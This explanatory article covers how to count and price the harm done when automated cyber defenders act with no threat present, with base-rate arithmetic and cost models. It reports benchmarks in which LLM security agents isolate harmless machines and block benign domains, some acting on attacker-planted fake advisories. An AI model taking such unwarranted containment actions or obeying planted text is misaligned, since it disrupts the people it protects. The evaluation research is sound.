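# Measuring the damage automated defenders do when there is no threat

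## What a needless intervention is and how it does damage

An automated defender watches for threats and can act against them without waiting for a person to approve. Examples include security software that cuts an infected laptop off from the office network, a stock exchange's automatic trading halt, and an implanted defibrillator that shocks a heart out of a dangerous rhythm. All of them sometimes act when nothing is wrong. When that happens, the only harm comes from the intervention itself, and evaluators who score a defender only by the attacks it stops will miss it.

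Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, work through a case of needless intervention in a company's network. A defender detects a large number of files being renamed on an important application server. Ransomware, the malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment for the key, can produce the same pattern, so the defender cuts the server off from the network, ends its open sessions and freezes the account under which its software runs. But there is no attacker. The company's own staff are moving the files in bulk, with approval, and the defender's response takes down a service that customers use.

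Kang and colleagues constructed this scenario to try out a scheme for auditing defenders, and they describe their evaluation as analytic, not as a measurement of any working security team. The defender detected the renaming correctly but lacked the context, because nobody had entered the migration into the limits that governed when it could act alone. In the illustrative audit, the company passes on record-keeping, on the ability of staff to override the defender and on the ability to undo the isolation, even though customers lost the service.

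Security staff often use "false positive" for both false alarms and needless interventions. A false alarm is an alert that goes off when no threat is present, while a needless intervention is an action against something that was not under threat. A person can investigate a false alarm and decide to leave a server running, but if the defender has needlessly shut the server down, it is already off by the time anyone investigates.

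### The four outcomes of a decision

A defender's mildest action is to raise an alert. OpenC2 is a standard vocabulary for the stronger measures, reproduced in a 2023 report by the Alan Turing Institute and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. To "deny" is to block something, for instance by keeping network traffic from reaching its destination. To "contain" is to isolate a file, a process or a whole machine so that it cannot reach anything else. To "stop" is to shut down a system or an activity. To "delete" is to remove data such as files, and to "restore" is to return a system to an earlier known state. A defender that wipes a machine and rebuilds it from a saved copy does both.

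Of these, containment matters most when defenders act without human supervision. It means cutting off a computer, an account or a network address to stop an attack from spreading. Microsoft Defender, for example, contains a device by blocking all communication to and from it.

Whatever the action, a decision to take it or not can turn out in four ways.

| | The defender intervenes | The defender holds back |
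|---|---|---|
| **A threat is present** | Right action | Missed threat |
| **No threat is present** | Needless intervention | Right inaction |

One example of a right action comes from Microsoft's account of an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. Microsoft Defender automatically isolated a single computer and stopped a multi-stage attack within 128 seconds. Microsoft is describing its own product, however, and vendors have little reason to publish their products' mistakes. Right inaction happens nearly all the time on a healthy network, when the defender examines ordinary activity and leaves it alone. It produces no incident or report, so it is easy to forget when judging how well a defender performs.

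The table sorts decisions by whether there was actually a threat, not by how sensible they looked at the time. A human analyst who saw the same burst of file renaming might also have shut the system down. That affects who deserves blame, but not the damage to customers.

Two columns also don't show how drastic an intervention is. In Kang and colleagues' other scenario, also invented, clocks drift apart after maintenance and one-time login codes stop working. The defender mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the entire organisation. Kang and colleagues suggest milder responses, including limiting the rate of login attempts, asking for extra proof of identity and blocking only particular sources. These would also have been needless with no attacker present, but a slow login is a nuisance, while locking out every employee can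 halt a company.

### Kinds of damage

The most visible damage is lost service. An isolated computer is of little use to its owner until someone reconnects it, and if other systems depend on it, people whose own machines are still connected can lose service too. The number of machines a defender isolates is therefore a poor guide to the number of people it stops from working. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an automated defender, guards against what it calls "own-goals", such as quarantining the only working DNS server, which translates website and other names into network addresses. Isolating a machine that checks logins would cause similar harm. The design first tests each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network to predict such failures.

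Lost data comes mostly from the stronger actions. Wiping a disk destroys its files, and restoring a machine to yesterday's state discards whatever its owner did today. Isolation is milder and leaves files in place, but it can interrupt a task. A server that loses its connection halfway through a bulk migration may have moved only some of its files. *SENTINEL-RL* lets the defender act alone only where the action is reversible, such as ending a login session, and requires a person's permission for wiping data or destroying a credential.

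A needless intervention also takes up staff time, because somebody has to work out that the isolated machine was clean and then release it. In Defender, releasing a contained device or account only requires selecting it and clicking, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, but the investigation beforehand may take longer. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large organisations receive upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, and that in many of these organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. An analyst who spends an hour clearing a harmless laptop has an hour less for those alerts, and the laptop's owner has to wait in the meantime.

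The last kind of damage, later distrust, is the hardest to measure. People who have lost an afternoon's work to a needless isolation may ask for an exemption. Defender, for example, lets an administrator exclude whole groups of devices from automated containment. An exempted machine avoids further needless isolations but also gets no automatic protection during a real attack, so the original mistake can do its worst damage much later, by causing a threat to be missed.

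Trust in AI security tools already appears to be low. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of security practitioners by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. About two-thirds of respondents said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and only 37% were confident in AI decisions on incident response without human review. One respondent described treating the AI as a "digital intern" whose work the team checks. The survey does not show that needless interventions caused the distrust, since bad advice of any sort could have caused it.

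### Needless, or costly but warranted

A defensive measure can do a lot of damage even when it is needed. In November 2026 a series of outages hit large American institutions, and some of them came from hurried attempts to patch software. Matishak reported in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026) that an internal network that National Security Agency (NSA) staff use to exchange classified information was disrupted for three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after patches for PHP, a very widely used programming language, some systems did "not come back up" as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* gives the same cause, citing Clayton and several other sources.

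The evidence is more mixed for the banks. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, blamed recent glitches on real-time security patching connected with AI (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase attributed its own trouble to a software bug (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Microsoft's outage a few days earlier came from a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun to roll out in the summer.

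Where patching caused the disruption, it was to fix real and serious vulnerabilities in PHP, which AI tools had helped to find and organisations were racing to close before attackers could get in. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, quoted in Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but better than a collapse. The NSA's systems would have stayed open to attack if it had left PHP alone, whereas the company in the ransomware scenario only had to leave its server alone for the migration to finish without incident.

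Some of those outage hours may have been avoidable. Amit Shah, the head of a software company, told Forlini that the people who approve a patch see a recommendation and not the systems the patch will touch. If he is right, the decision to patch was right but was carried out poorly, and more testing would have prevented some of the damage. Steinhauer's reply is in effect that testing takes time and that attackers use that time too. They disagree about how to carry out a warranted measure. People also made these decisions, while AI mostly found the flaws, so the outages are weak evidence of how often automated defenders act without cause. They do show why an evaluator cannot tell from the length of an outage whether the intervention behind it was needless, and has to know whether there was a threat.

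### What organisations run today

Defenders that isolate machines on their own are ordinary commercial products. Many use a fixed set of responses, often written as a playbook, a script that runs a set sequence of actions when a certain pattern of alerts appears. Microsoft recommends that customers set Defender to "Full", which handles threats automatically, and even the "Semi" setting allows containment without manual approval.

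Newer systems give the same powers to AI agents. In July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber put on general sale an agent that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) is better evidence about mistakes than a product launch. For that paper, researchers fed a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day run into a simulator of a company's response. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under another, a "malicious" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8 isolated the suspect machine or account at once, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and anything in between went to a person.

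Automatic containment was faster, with a median of 8.9 minutes against 28.7, and it cut human reviews from 76 a day to 6. It also contained fewer attacks, 17 against 32, in part because the model dismissed some real ones as benign. Of its 16 actions a day, 2 were against harmless activity that resembled an attack, such as an engineer working during an incident. When the researchers raised the confidence threshold to 0.95, actions fell to 14 a day and needless ones to 1.3, so the stricter rule prevented 0.7 needless actions a day but also about 1.3 correct ones. The company was simulated, so no real engineer lost access, and a real company may have more or less harmless activity that looks like an attack. The test still shows that a language model with the power to isolate can both miss attacks and act against harmless activity. The researchers concluded that a model should have this power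 only for a narrow set of actions, where confidence is high and the effects are limited.

It is less clear how many organisations have gone this far. In 2023 CSET found no autonomous cyber defence in operational use, though its definition required a system to compose its own courses of action, which a scripted playbook does not. SANS (2026) reports that by June 2026, 79% of security operations centres, the teams that watch over an organisation's networks, used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined way of working. In Bromiley's survey, 39% of practitioners used AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those with AI in use called their deployment fully autonomous. Kang and colleagues write that fully unattended cyber defence is "not yet ordinary practice". Unattended containment is therefore fairly common, but within operations that people still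 run.

Bromiley, who works for a security vendor, found that 45% of organisations track the time and money that AI saves them, but only 17% formally track the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a defender treats as threats.

### A worked example

Suppose an office has 1,000 computers and a defender that judges each of them once an hour, which makes 24,000 judgements a day. An attacker compromises one computer every ten days, and to keep the sums simple, the defender judges each compromise only once. The base rate, the share of all judged cases in which a threat is present, is therefore very low. The defender catches 95% of compromises, but it also isolates 0.1% of the clean computers it judges. Every isolation lasts 30 minutes, whether or not the computer was compromised. These figures are illustrative.

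Researchers and practitioners have taken three approaches to scoring such a defender. The first is to report how often it intervenes wrongly. The second is to assign a penalty to every intervention, including correct ones, and add the total to the losses that attackers cause. The third is to work out what would have happened had the defender done nothing, and score it only on the difference between that and what did happen.

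## The view that wrong interventions should be counted

The simplest way to score the office's defender is to count the clean computers it isolates. An evaluator needs only a log of the defender's actions and a record of which computers were really under attack, and doesn't have to decide what an hour without a laptop is worth. A law firm and a call centre would value that hour very differently, but they can agree that the defender isolated 24 clean computers on Tuesday.

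Counts also let a buyer compare products. Suppose two defenders run on the same network for a week and stop the same attacks, but one isolates 5 clean machines and the other 50. The first is clearly better, but a list of stopped attacks would show them as equal. A defender that isolates machines at the slightest oddity will top such a list because it stops nearly every attack, but it will also isolate by far the most clean machines.

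A count of wrong interventions needs a denominator. Fifty needless isolations would severely disrupt an office with 60 computers but would barely be noticed in a company with 100,000. The usual measure is the false-positive rate, which divides the count by the number of harmless cases. When attacks are rare, a very disruptive defender can look excellent by this measure.

### Why most interventions can be wrong when few judgements are

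*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explained the problem for systems that raise alarms and leave the response to people. The paper starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

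Bayes' rule gives the general result. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

The left-hand side is the chance that an alarm signals a real intrusion, which is the detector's precision. On the right, P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is the share of intrusions that set off the alarm, and P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate. Because P(I) is tiny and P(not I) is close to 1, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

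Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, about 58% are. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. If each batch of ten records counts as one event, that is 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

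The expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although a few of the better ones came close. Axelsson concluded that evaluators should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect rather than the number of false alarms that could have occurred.

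Axelsson acknowledged that the two intrusions a day were an assumption, but the argument holds as long as attacks are rare compared with harmless activity. False alarms are also more serious when the system can act on them. Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore a detector that was wrong half the time, but when a system isolates a machine by mistake, the machine is cut off even if the officer ignores the alert.

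In the office with 1,000 computers, one compromise occurs every ten days and the defender has a 95% chance of catching it, so it makes an average of 0.095 correct isolations a day. It also judges clean computers about 24,000 times a day and is wrong 0.1% of the time, which adds about 24 needless isolations. Precision is therefore 0.095 ÷ 24.095, or about 0.4%. Even with this low error rate, the defender isolates about 250 clean computers for each compromised one.

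If the defender caught every compromise, its precision would rise only from 0.39% to 0.41%. For half of its isolations to be correct, it could be wrong in only about 1 in 250,000 judgements about clean systems.

Published results can look much better than this because test data often contain a far higher share of attacks than a real network does. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that their defender caught 96.1% of attacks with a precision of 99.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.8%, against false-positive rates of 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. The defender's three figures are consistent only if about 86% of the test cases were attacks. With the same error rates in the office, it would make 432 needless isolations a day, and about 1 isolation in 4,500 would be correct. Its improvement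 over the earlier methods may be real, but its precision depends as much on the share of attacks in the dataset as on the defender itself.

### Counting what language models do with containment tools

*OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) applies the counting approach to language models that can act. It simulates a security incident in which the model under test can search logs and open emails and alerts. The model also has three containment tools, which isolate a computer, block an internet domain and reset a user's account. A second model plays the attacker, who sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen password, moves to another computer, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The defender has 15 steps to investigate and respond. A program checks each containment action against an answer key, so a model gets no credit for just writing that a computer should be isolated.

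Barnes ran each model through 40 of these episodes. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all of them, first acting at step 4 on average, and made at least one wrong containment in 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took containment action in 62.5%, first acting between steps 10 and 11 on average, and made at least one wrong containment in 45%. Whenever the models acted, they also identified the real threat, so Barnes concluded that they lacked restraint rather than the ability to detect attacks.

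A follow-up, *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), extends the results to eight models. Its latest leaderboard dates from 19 February 2026, so it excludes models released since. In the table, the third column of figures follows from the previous two, because a model can make a wrong containment only in an episode where it acts.

| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of acting episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containments per correct one |
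|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.79 |

Kimi K2.5 ties for the lowest rate of wrong containment across all episodes, but only because it often does nothing. When only the episodes where a model acted are counted, Kimi K2.5 makes mistakes more often than GPT-5.2, and Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from 37.5 percentage points to about 10. In all 15 episodes where Sonnet 4.5 took no action, the attacker got as far as sending data out. A count of wrong interventions always favors a defender that stays idle, so an evaluator has to report missed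 threats alongside it.

The second column of figures shows what Barnes calls the "false positive rate", the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment. GPT-5.2's 82.5% therefore does not mean that it contained 82.5% of harmless computers, or that 82.5% of its actions were wrong. An episode with six wrong containments counts the same as an episode with one.

The last column is what Barnes calls "blast radius". Here it means the ratio of wrong containments to correct ones, though in security the phrase ordinarily refers to how far damage spreads. A model that makes four wrong and ten correct containments scores 0.4, while one that makes one of each scores 1.0 despite making a quarter as many wrong containments. The ratio is also the same whether the model cut off a spare laptop or the payroll system. It does add information that the per-episode rate lacks. Sonnet 4.6 erred in nearly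 every episode but made only about two wrong containments for every five correct ones, while Opus 4.6 made about four for every five.

Barnes also measured how often a model looked up trusted evidence about a target before containing it. GPT-5.2 did so for only 37.5% of its containments, which suggests that it often acted on prior expectations. According to *Frontier security agents lack restraint*, GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless domains with names such as "billing" and "hr-portal". But failure to check cannot be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 checked before 72.2% of its containments, the highest rate of the eight models, and still made a wrong one in 92.5% of episodes.

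Forty episodes is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval around Sonnet 4.5's 45% runs from about 31% to 60%, and the one around GPT-5.2's 82.5% from about 68% to 91%. The difference between those two models is probably real, but the difference between Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2, for example, may be due to chance.

The largest gap in the test is that every episode has a real attack, so the models never face an ordinary day on which the right response is to do nothing. A model that always contains something will get at least part of each episode right, but on a network with no attack it would only do damage. Every episode also includes text that the attacker planted to mislead the defender, such as a fake security advisory. GPT-5.2 took an action based on details from one of the more plausible fakes in 25% of episodes, and Opus 4.6 did so in 45%. The attacker may therefore have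 caused some of the wrong containments, and the rates could be higher or lower where nobody is trying to provoke the defender.

Even so, the separate counts are more informative than the test's overall score. A model earns 1 point for a correct containment and loses half a point for a wrong one. On the leaderboard published by OpenSec (2026), the deduction stops at 1 point for each type of action, so a model that has isolated two harmless computers can isolate a third without losing more points. A model loses no points directly for missing the attack. Of the four models in Barnes's original test, Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong containment and also the lowest overall score. A small model that Barnes trained on this scoring scheme made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes and a correct one in 47.5%.

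### False alerts that a model accepts

Two other tests do include harmless activity, but the models in them only give verdicts and cannot take containment actions. These tests count false alarms, which lead to needless interventions only if an organisation acts on the verdicts.

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (*SIR-Bench*, 2026) tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 alerts, 475 from simulated attacks and 319 from legitimate activity that resembled an attack. The legitimate activity included routine administration, files that their owners had deliberately made public and access by partner companies. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alerts, mistaking the other 85 for attacks. The researchers estimate that human analysts working under time pressure recognise 85–90% of real incidents and correctly reject 70–80% of false alerts.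 The agent was therefore better than people at spotting attacks and about as good at dismissing false alerts.

The agent rejected 82.7% of false alerts about misconfigured systems but only 47.8% of those about malicious files, where its logs did not record what happened inside the machine. (The figures for the four alert categories, weighted by number of cases, average about 69%, somewhat below the published overall figure.) A company that let the agent isolate machines might reasonably start with the categories where it makes fewer mistakes.

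Each case in this test is an alert that a detector has already raised, and 60% of the alerts are real, so the cases are very different from network activity as a whole. The agent's precision on them is about 84%, but it fails to reject 26.6% of the false alerts. Fuchs gives a figure of 3,000 alerts a day for large organisations. If 40% of those were false, as in the test, the agent would mistake about 320 harmless alerts a day for attacks.

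Begimher and colleagues also combine the two results in one score that gives nine times as much weight to catching attacks as to rejecting false alerts. They reason that a missed attack lets the attacker stay, while a false alarm "wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm". This weighting is reasonable for an agent that advises an analyst. If the agent's verdict automatically disconnected a server, a false alarm would do direct harm, and the nine-to-one ratio would need a new justification.

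In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of what programs on a computer did, the raw material that comes before an alert verdict. In their test, AuditBench, the records are split into chunks and the models judge whether each chunk contains an attack. On harmless records from a large public dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 chunks (80%) as attacks, while GPT-5 flagged 12 (8%). Both models caught all five attacks in that part of the test, so they would have tied on a score based only on detection.

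The researchers examined 19 false positives that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One harmless scheduled task, "clear_logs", ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat", which two models treated as strong evidence that someone was destroying records. In 17 of the 19, the models also cited a suspicious-looking sequence of events. Similar clues misled the defender in Kang and colleagues' file-migration scenario.

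However, most mistakes were not widely shared. Another 350 were each made by only one or two models, which suggests that a defender could avoid many needless interventions by acting only when several models agree. Anand and colleagues propose combining models this way but did not test it, and the rule might also cause the defender to miss attacks that only one model detects.

### Disputes about what was wrong

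Counting avoids arguments about prices, but evaluators still need to agree on which interventions were wrong. That is easy when a defender isolates a computer that has no connection with an attack, but other cases are harder. For example, the answer key in *Frontier security agents lack restraint* counts it as wrong when GPT-5.2 isolates the computer that the attacker moves to, or is about to move to, within the network. A human responder might well isolate that computer as a precaution.

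Anand and colleagues met the same difficulty. They judged that four of their 19 shared false positives would be hard to label without outside knowledge, including a case where someone had switched off system integrity checks. They kept the dataset's official label of "benign" but noted that different security teams might respond differently. Even under controlled conditions, the security engineers who labelled cases for Begimher and colleagues initially disagreed about 8% of them. On a live network, there are no correct labels to check against, and an investigator may never establish whether an isolated computer was clean.

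The method remains useful despite these disputes, because a disagreement over 8% of cases cannot explain the difference between 116 false positives and 12. But it can easily reverse the ranking of two defenders whose counts are close, so an evaluator should publish the disputed cases along with the total.

### What to divide the count by

The office example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Every row below describes the same defender on the same network and assumes that its mistakes are independent.

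| Denominator | Result |
|---|---|
| Judgements of clean computers | 0.1% are wrong |
| Computers per day | 0.024 needless isolations each, or one every six weeks |
| Episodes of one hour | 63% contain a needless isolation |
| Episodes of one day | Practically 100% contain one |
| Isolations | 99.6% are needless |
| Compromises caught | About 250 needless isolations for each |

The figures in the top and fifth rows are both accurate, so a vendor could advertise the former and a critic could quote the latter. The rate per judgement is especially easy to misread because it depends on how the designers divide the defender's work into judgements. If the defender checked every computer once a minute instead of once an hour and still misjudged 0.1% of clean ones each time, it would make 1,440 needless isolations a day with no change in its false-positive rate.

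AuditBench reports a case in which the false-positive rate rose while the number of false alarms fell. When Anand and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of harmless records in chunks of 200 lines, it flagged 26 of 39 chunks, or 67%. When they gave it the same records in chunks of 1,600 lines, it flagged all 7. For tasks such as finding an attacker's moves between computers, the researchers calculated the rate per log line instead. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a false-positive rate of only 0.05% on the public dataset, but it raised 33 false alarms and found 6 of 19 real moves.

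The rate per episode depends on the episode's length, as the two middle rows of the table show. Barnes's percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within that test, where every episode has the same 15-step limit, but nobody can convert them into needless isolations per week.

Precision measures how likely it is that an isolated laptop was really compromised, which matters to the person who receives it. Its weakness is that it changes with the number of attacks. If the office had ten compromises a day instead of one every ten days, the same defender's precision would rise from 0.4% to 28%, although it would still isolate about 24 clean computers a day. A company under constant attack will therefore report better precision than a rarely attacked company using the same product.

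The rate per computer per day is the best of these for measuring needless harm. It hardly changes with the number of attacks, designers cannot alter it by dividing the work differently, and an office manager can understand it without training in statistics. It still depends on what people do on the computers, since a software company will produce more odd-looking activity than a reception desk. If an evaluator publishes the raw count along with the numbers of computers, days, judgements and attacks, readers can work out the other rates.

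### A laptop and a hospital server

The main objection to counting needless interventions is that it treats them all as equally bad. Suppose a hospital tests two defenders for a month. One needlessly isolates 24 office laptops for half an hour each. The other needlessly isolates only the server that holds patients' records, and doctors on every ward lose access to test results and prescriptions. The second defender is 24 times better by the count, but few hospitals would choose it.

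Supporters of counting can reply that the evaluator should weight each intervention by the importance of the system it affected. If a laptop counts as 1 and the records server as 500, the totals become 24 and 500, and the ranking reverses. Many organisations already keep a list of their critical systems, and evaluators could base the weights on it.

But this reply gives up much of what made counting attractive. Someone has to decide that the server counts as 500 laptops and not 20, and with a weight of 20 the defender that isolated it would still get the better score. Actions of different severity and isolations of different lengths need weights too. An evaluator who sets all of these is estimating the damage each intervention does, in laptops instead of money. Two hospitals that disagree about the weights can no longer agree on the score.

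An evaluation can report needless isolations of laptops, ordinary servers and critical servers separately, without adding them up. If one defender makes fewer mistakes in every category and catches as many attacks, it is better whatever weights the categories are given. In the hospital's case, though, each defender is better in one category and worse in another. The hospital can see from the separate counts exactly what it is choosing between, but it cannot rank the two defenders without deciding how many needless laptop isolations are as bad as needlessly isolating the server.

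## The view that every intervention should be given a price

The hospital could rank its two defenders if it knew what each isolation cost. Suppose half an hour without a laptop costs it $25 and half an hour without the records server costs $50,000. Then the first defender did $600 of needless damage in a month and the second did $50,000. The evaluator can add to each figure the losses from attacks that the defender failed to stop, and the defender with the lower total is better.

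Credit card companies already think this way about fraud. A detector that misses one $9,000 purchase on a stolen card makes fewer errors than one that misses ten $5 purchases, but it costs the company 180 times as much. Stolfo, Fan and colleagues worked on fraud detection for banks and concluded in *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection* that the usual statistical measures, such as the share of cases a detector gets right, were "misleading and perhaps inappropriate" for the job.

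Pricing every intervention also includes the damage done by correct ones, which a count of wrong interventions leaves out. The owner of a compromised laptop still loses half an hour's work when a defender intervenes. If one defender wipes a compromised machine and another stops the same attack by ending a single login session, neither intervention is needless, but the first defender's total will be higher because it did more damage.

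### Damage, response and operational cost

*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) applied this reasoning to computer security and sorted the costs into three kinds. Damage cost is the harm an attack does if nobody stops it. Response cost is what it takes to act on an alarm, including staff time and downtime. Operational cost is the computing needed to watch the network. For today's AI agents, that includes the bill for running the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) put that bill at about $3 for every 1,000 points Claude Opus 4.8 earned in a 10,300-point investigation contest.

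Lee and colleagues calculated damage by multiplying the importance of the target by the severity of the attack. Importance is 5 for a firewall, 2 for a Unix workstation and 1 for a Windows workstation. Severity is 100 for taking full control of a machine, 30 for knocking a service offline and 2 for scanning the network for information. Knocking a service offline therefore does 150 points of damage on a firewall and 60 on a Unix workstation. The basic cost of a response ranges from 5 points for a simple scan to 60 for a remote attack that gains full control.

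The defender responds only if the damage is at least as large as the cost of responding. A simple scan does 2 points of damage and responding takes 5 points, so the defender just records it, even when it is certain the scan is real.

The damage total for a false alarm includes the resources used in the response and a penalty for interrupting legitimate activity. Lee and colleagues suggest that if the defender cuts off a legitimate connection, the penalty can equal the damage of a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable, on the same machine. The user is locked out either way. On their scale, a web server has an importance of 4, so needlessly cutting users off from it would add a penalty of 120 points.

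The approach was tested on recorded traffic from a simulated military network. Never responding would have cost 38,256 points, and a perfect detector that responded only when it was worthwhile would have cost 24,046. Six versions of the detector cost between 27,105 and 28,255 points when they responded to every attack they detected. When they ignored attacks that would cost less than the response, they cost between 24,646 and 25,776, about 9% less. The version with the fewest errors was wrong in 0.085% of cases, but it cost 100 points more than a version that was wrong in 0.122%.

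Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the mix of attacks in the data. It also depends on the penalties they set, since ignoring scans saves points only because they had decided that scans do little damage.

Later researchers kept the framework but disagreed about how to assign the costs. In *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris (2008) assumed that a false alarm costs much less than a missed attack. That assumption, like Begimher and colleagues' nine-to-one weighting, suits a detector that only advises an analyst. *Survivor* (2019), a system that helps a computer keep running during an intrusion, chooses among possible responses by how much each would reduce the service's availability. It uses labels such as "low" and "high" instead of dollars because its designers assumed that most organisations lack records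 of past intrusions and accurate values for their systems.

A fixed price for each type of response is simple but often wrong. In Kang and colleagues' scenario, isolating the application server did more harm during the file migration than it would have on a quiet night. *REACT* (2024), a response system for vehicles, distinguishes fixed prices from prices that a formula adjusts and prices that the system recalculates from live data. Only live prices could reflect that a migration is under way, or that one of two DNS servers has failed and the other has become irreplaceable.

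Some cost models also leave out the main harm. *Joint Security-vs-QoS Game Theoretical Optimization for Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (2023), which reviews methods of choosing a response, criticises one model for including only processor time and memory. Under that model, blocking every customer would count as a minor harm because it uses very little of either.

### When acting is worth the cost

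The rule Lee and colleagues used compares damage with response cost as if the detector were certain, but a defender usually has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, given what the defender has seen, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would prevent if the threat is real.

If the defender acts, the company pays C. If the defender holds back, the company loses L when the threat is real and nothing when it isn't, which averages p × L. Acting is cheaper when

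C < p × L, or equivalently p > C/L.

When p is 1, this rule is the same as Lee and colleagues' rule, apart from ties. When p is lower, acting can still be worthwhile if the loss is large enough. An action that costs $1 and prevents a loss of $1,000 is worth taking if more than one in 1,000 suspected threats is real, so a defender could follow the rule and still be wrong nearly every time it acts.

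L includes only the damage that acting prevents. If the attacker has already copied the customer database, isolating the computer does not undo the theft, so L excludes that harm. If another safeguard would have stopped the attack anyway, L is close to zero, even if the attack could have been severe.

The formula also assumes that a needless intervention costs the same as a warranted one. If a needless one costs C₀ and a warranted one C₁, the threshold becomes

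p > C₀ ÷ (C₀ + L − C₁).

A company that thinks needless isolations do extra damage, for example by leading staff to ask for exemptions, can set C₀ higher so that the defender needs stronger evidence before it acts.

### The office in dollars

Suppose that in the office with 1,000 computers, an isolation costs $25 (half an hour of an employee's time at $50 an hour) and stopping a compromise prevents a loss of $20,000. The threshold is then 25 ÷ 20,000, or 0.125%. About 0.39% of the computers the defender isolates are compromised, about three times the threshold, so its isolations are worth making on average.

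The daily gain takes three steps:

1. The defender stops 0.095 compromises a day, which prevents 0.095 × $20,000 = $1,900 of losses.
2. It makes 24.095 isolations a day, right and wrong, which cost 24.095 × $25 = $602.
3. The gain is $1,900 − $602 = $1,298, or about $1,300 a day.

This is an average, and few days resemble it. On a typical day there is no attack, and the company loses about $600 to needless isolations. Over ten days these losses total $6,000, which the company recovers because it has a 95% chance of avoiding one $20,000 loss.

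A defender that is wrong 99.6% of the time can therefore be well worth having, which is the best argument for pricing interventions rather than counting them. But the defender is worth having only while isolations are cheap. Suppose ten of the 1,000 computers are servers that cost $5,000 each to isolate, and nothing else changes. The defender makes mistakes at the same rate, so 1% of its isolations are now of servers.

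| | Isolations a day | Cost of each | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers | 23.854 | $25 | $596 |
| Servers | 0.241 | $5,000 | $1,205 |
| All | 24.095 | | $1,801 |

The defender still prevents $1,900 of losses a day, so the gain falls to $99. It isolates a server only about once every four days, but those isolations make up two-thirds of the cost.

The threshold also shows how to fix this. For a server it is 5,000 ÷ 20,000, or 25%, and the defender's 0.39% is far below that. If the defender left servers alone and alerted a person instead, the company would save $1,205 a day in isolations and give up at most $19 a day in prevented losses. The gain would return to about $1,285. A compromised server may well cost more than $20,000, but the loss would have to exceed about $1.27 million for automatic isolation on this evidence to be worthwhile.

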